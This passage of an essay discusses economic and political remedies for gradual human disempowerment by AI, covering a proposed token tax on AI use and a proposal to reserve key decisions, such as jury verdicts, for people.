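Governments that get most of their revenue from workers will have less to spend if AI does the work. Irwin, Wu and Barez, in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε is an elasticity that determines the amount of taxable labour. With ε at 1 and α at 0.4, the maximum is 0.6 / 1.6, or 37.5 per cent of GDP. If capital's share rises to 0.9, the maximum falls to 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9 per cent.

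Irwin and colleagues suggest replacing some of the lost revenue with a token tax. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies charge by the token. With a tax of 10 per cent, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The money would go to the country where the customer lived, so countries without AI companies would benefit too. Cloud companies, which run the models on their computers, would check the number of tokens. If they couldn't do so reliably, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's workings. The researchers admit that reliable outside checks and fair standard rates are unsolved problems.

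A token tax could pay for pensions, hospitals and a basic income, so it would mainly protect against absolute disempowerment. It would not give anyone a social role. It might also do little to slow the replacement of workers, because Irwin and colleagues would tax final consumers but exempt sales between businesses, to avoid discouraging investment in AI. Even if the tax covered businesses, a firm that replaced a $40,000 clerk with $2,000 of AI would pay only $200 in tax.

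The tax would not make the government need its citizens' work either. A government that lived on token taxes would somewhat resemble one that lives on oil revenue. One difference is that consumers buy the tokens, so the government would want them to have money to spend. But it would need them only weakly if that money came from the government in the first place.

Competition threatens the tax. A company can download an open model and run it on its own computers, where nobody bills for tokens. AI firms may move their headquarters to countries with lower taxes. The United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies, and might do so again. Irwin and colleagues think that a large group of countries such as the European Union could withstand this pressure, but a small country probably could not.

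### Reserving decisions for people

Societies could also keep some decisions for humans even when AI would make them better. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) proposes this for the most important government decisions, arguing that people lose the ability to deliberate together if they stop doing it. He also wants long-term problems to have their own budgets, which politicians could change only with a large majority, so that new crises don't use up the money.

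Sahoo argues that milder remedies, such as letting people challenge an AI's decisions, only delay the loss, because challenging a decision takes the skills that are fading. In his simulation, people's ability to govern passes the point of no return after 15 to 20 years without such remedies and after 25 to 35 years with them. These numbers depend entirely on assumptions he chose, so they illustrate his argument rather than forecast what will happen. Ten or fifteen extra years would also be worth having if people used them to find a better remedy.

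Reserved decisions are the only one of these remedies that could protect agency, social role and meaning together. Juries are an existing example: twelve people with no special training decide whether a neighbour goes to prison, and the court can't proceed without them. If the law kept juries after AI had become better at weighing evidence, jurors would still have a real social role, because a defendant's freedom would depend on their decision. Many might find the role meaningful, although some would feel that it was artificial and unfair to the defendant. That concern would be reasonable if AI convicted fewer innocent people.

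Slow human decisions would also put a country at a disadvantage against faster rivals, most of all in war. Companies might avoid the courts by agreeing to let an AI settle their disputes in an afternoon. Even jury service could become a formality without any change in the law, because a juror who found the evidence confusing could go home and ask her AI how to vote. A wish-granting AI would tell her, unless its designers had decided it should hold back this kind of help.
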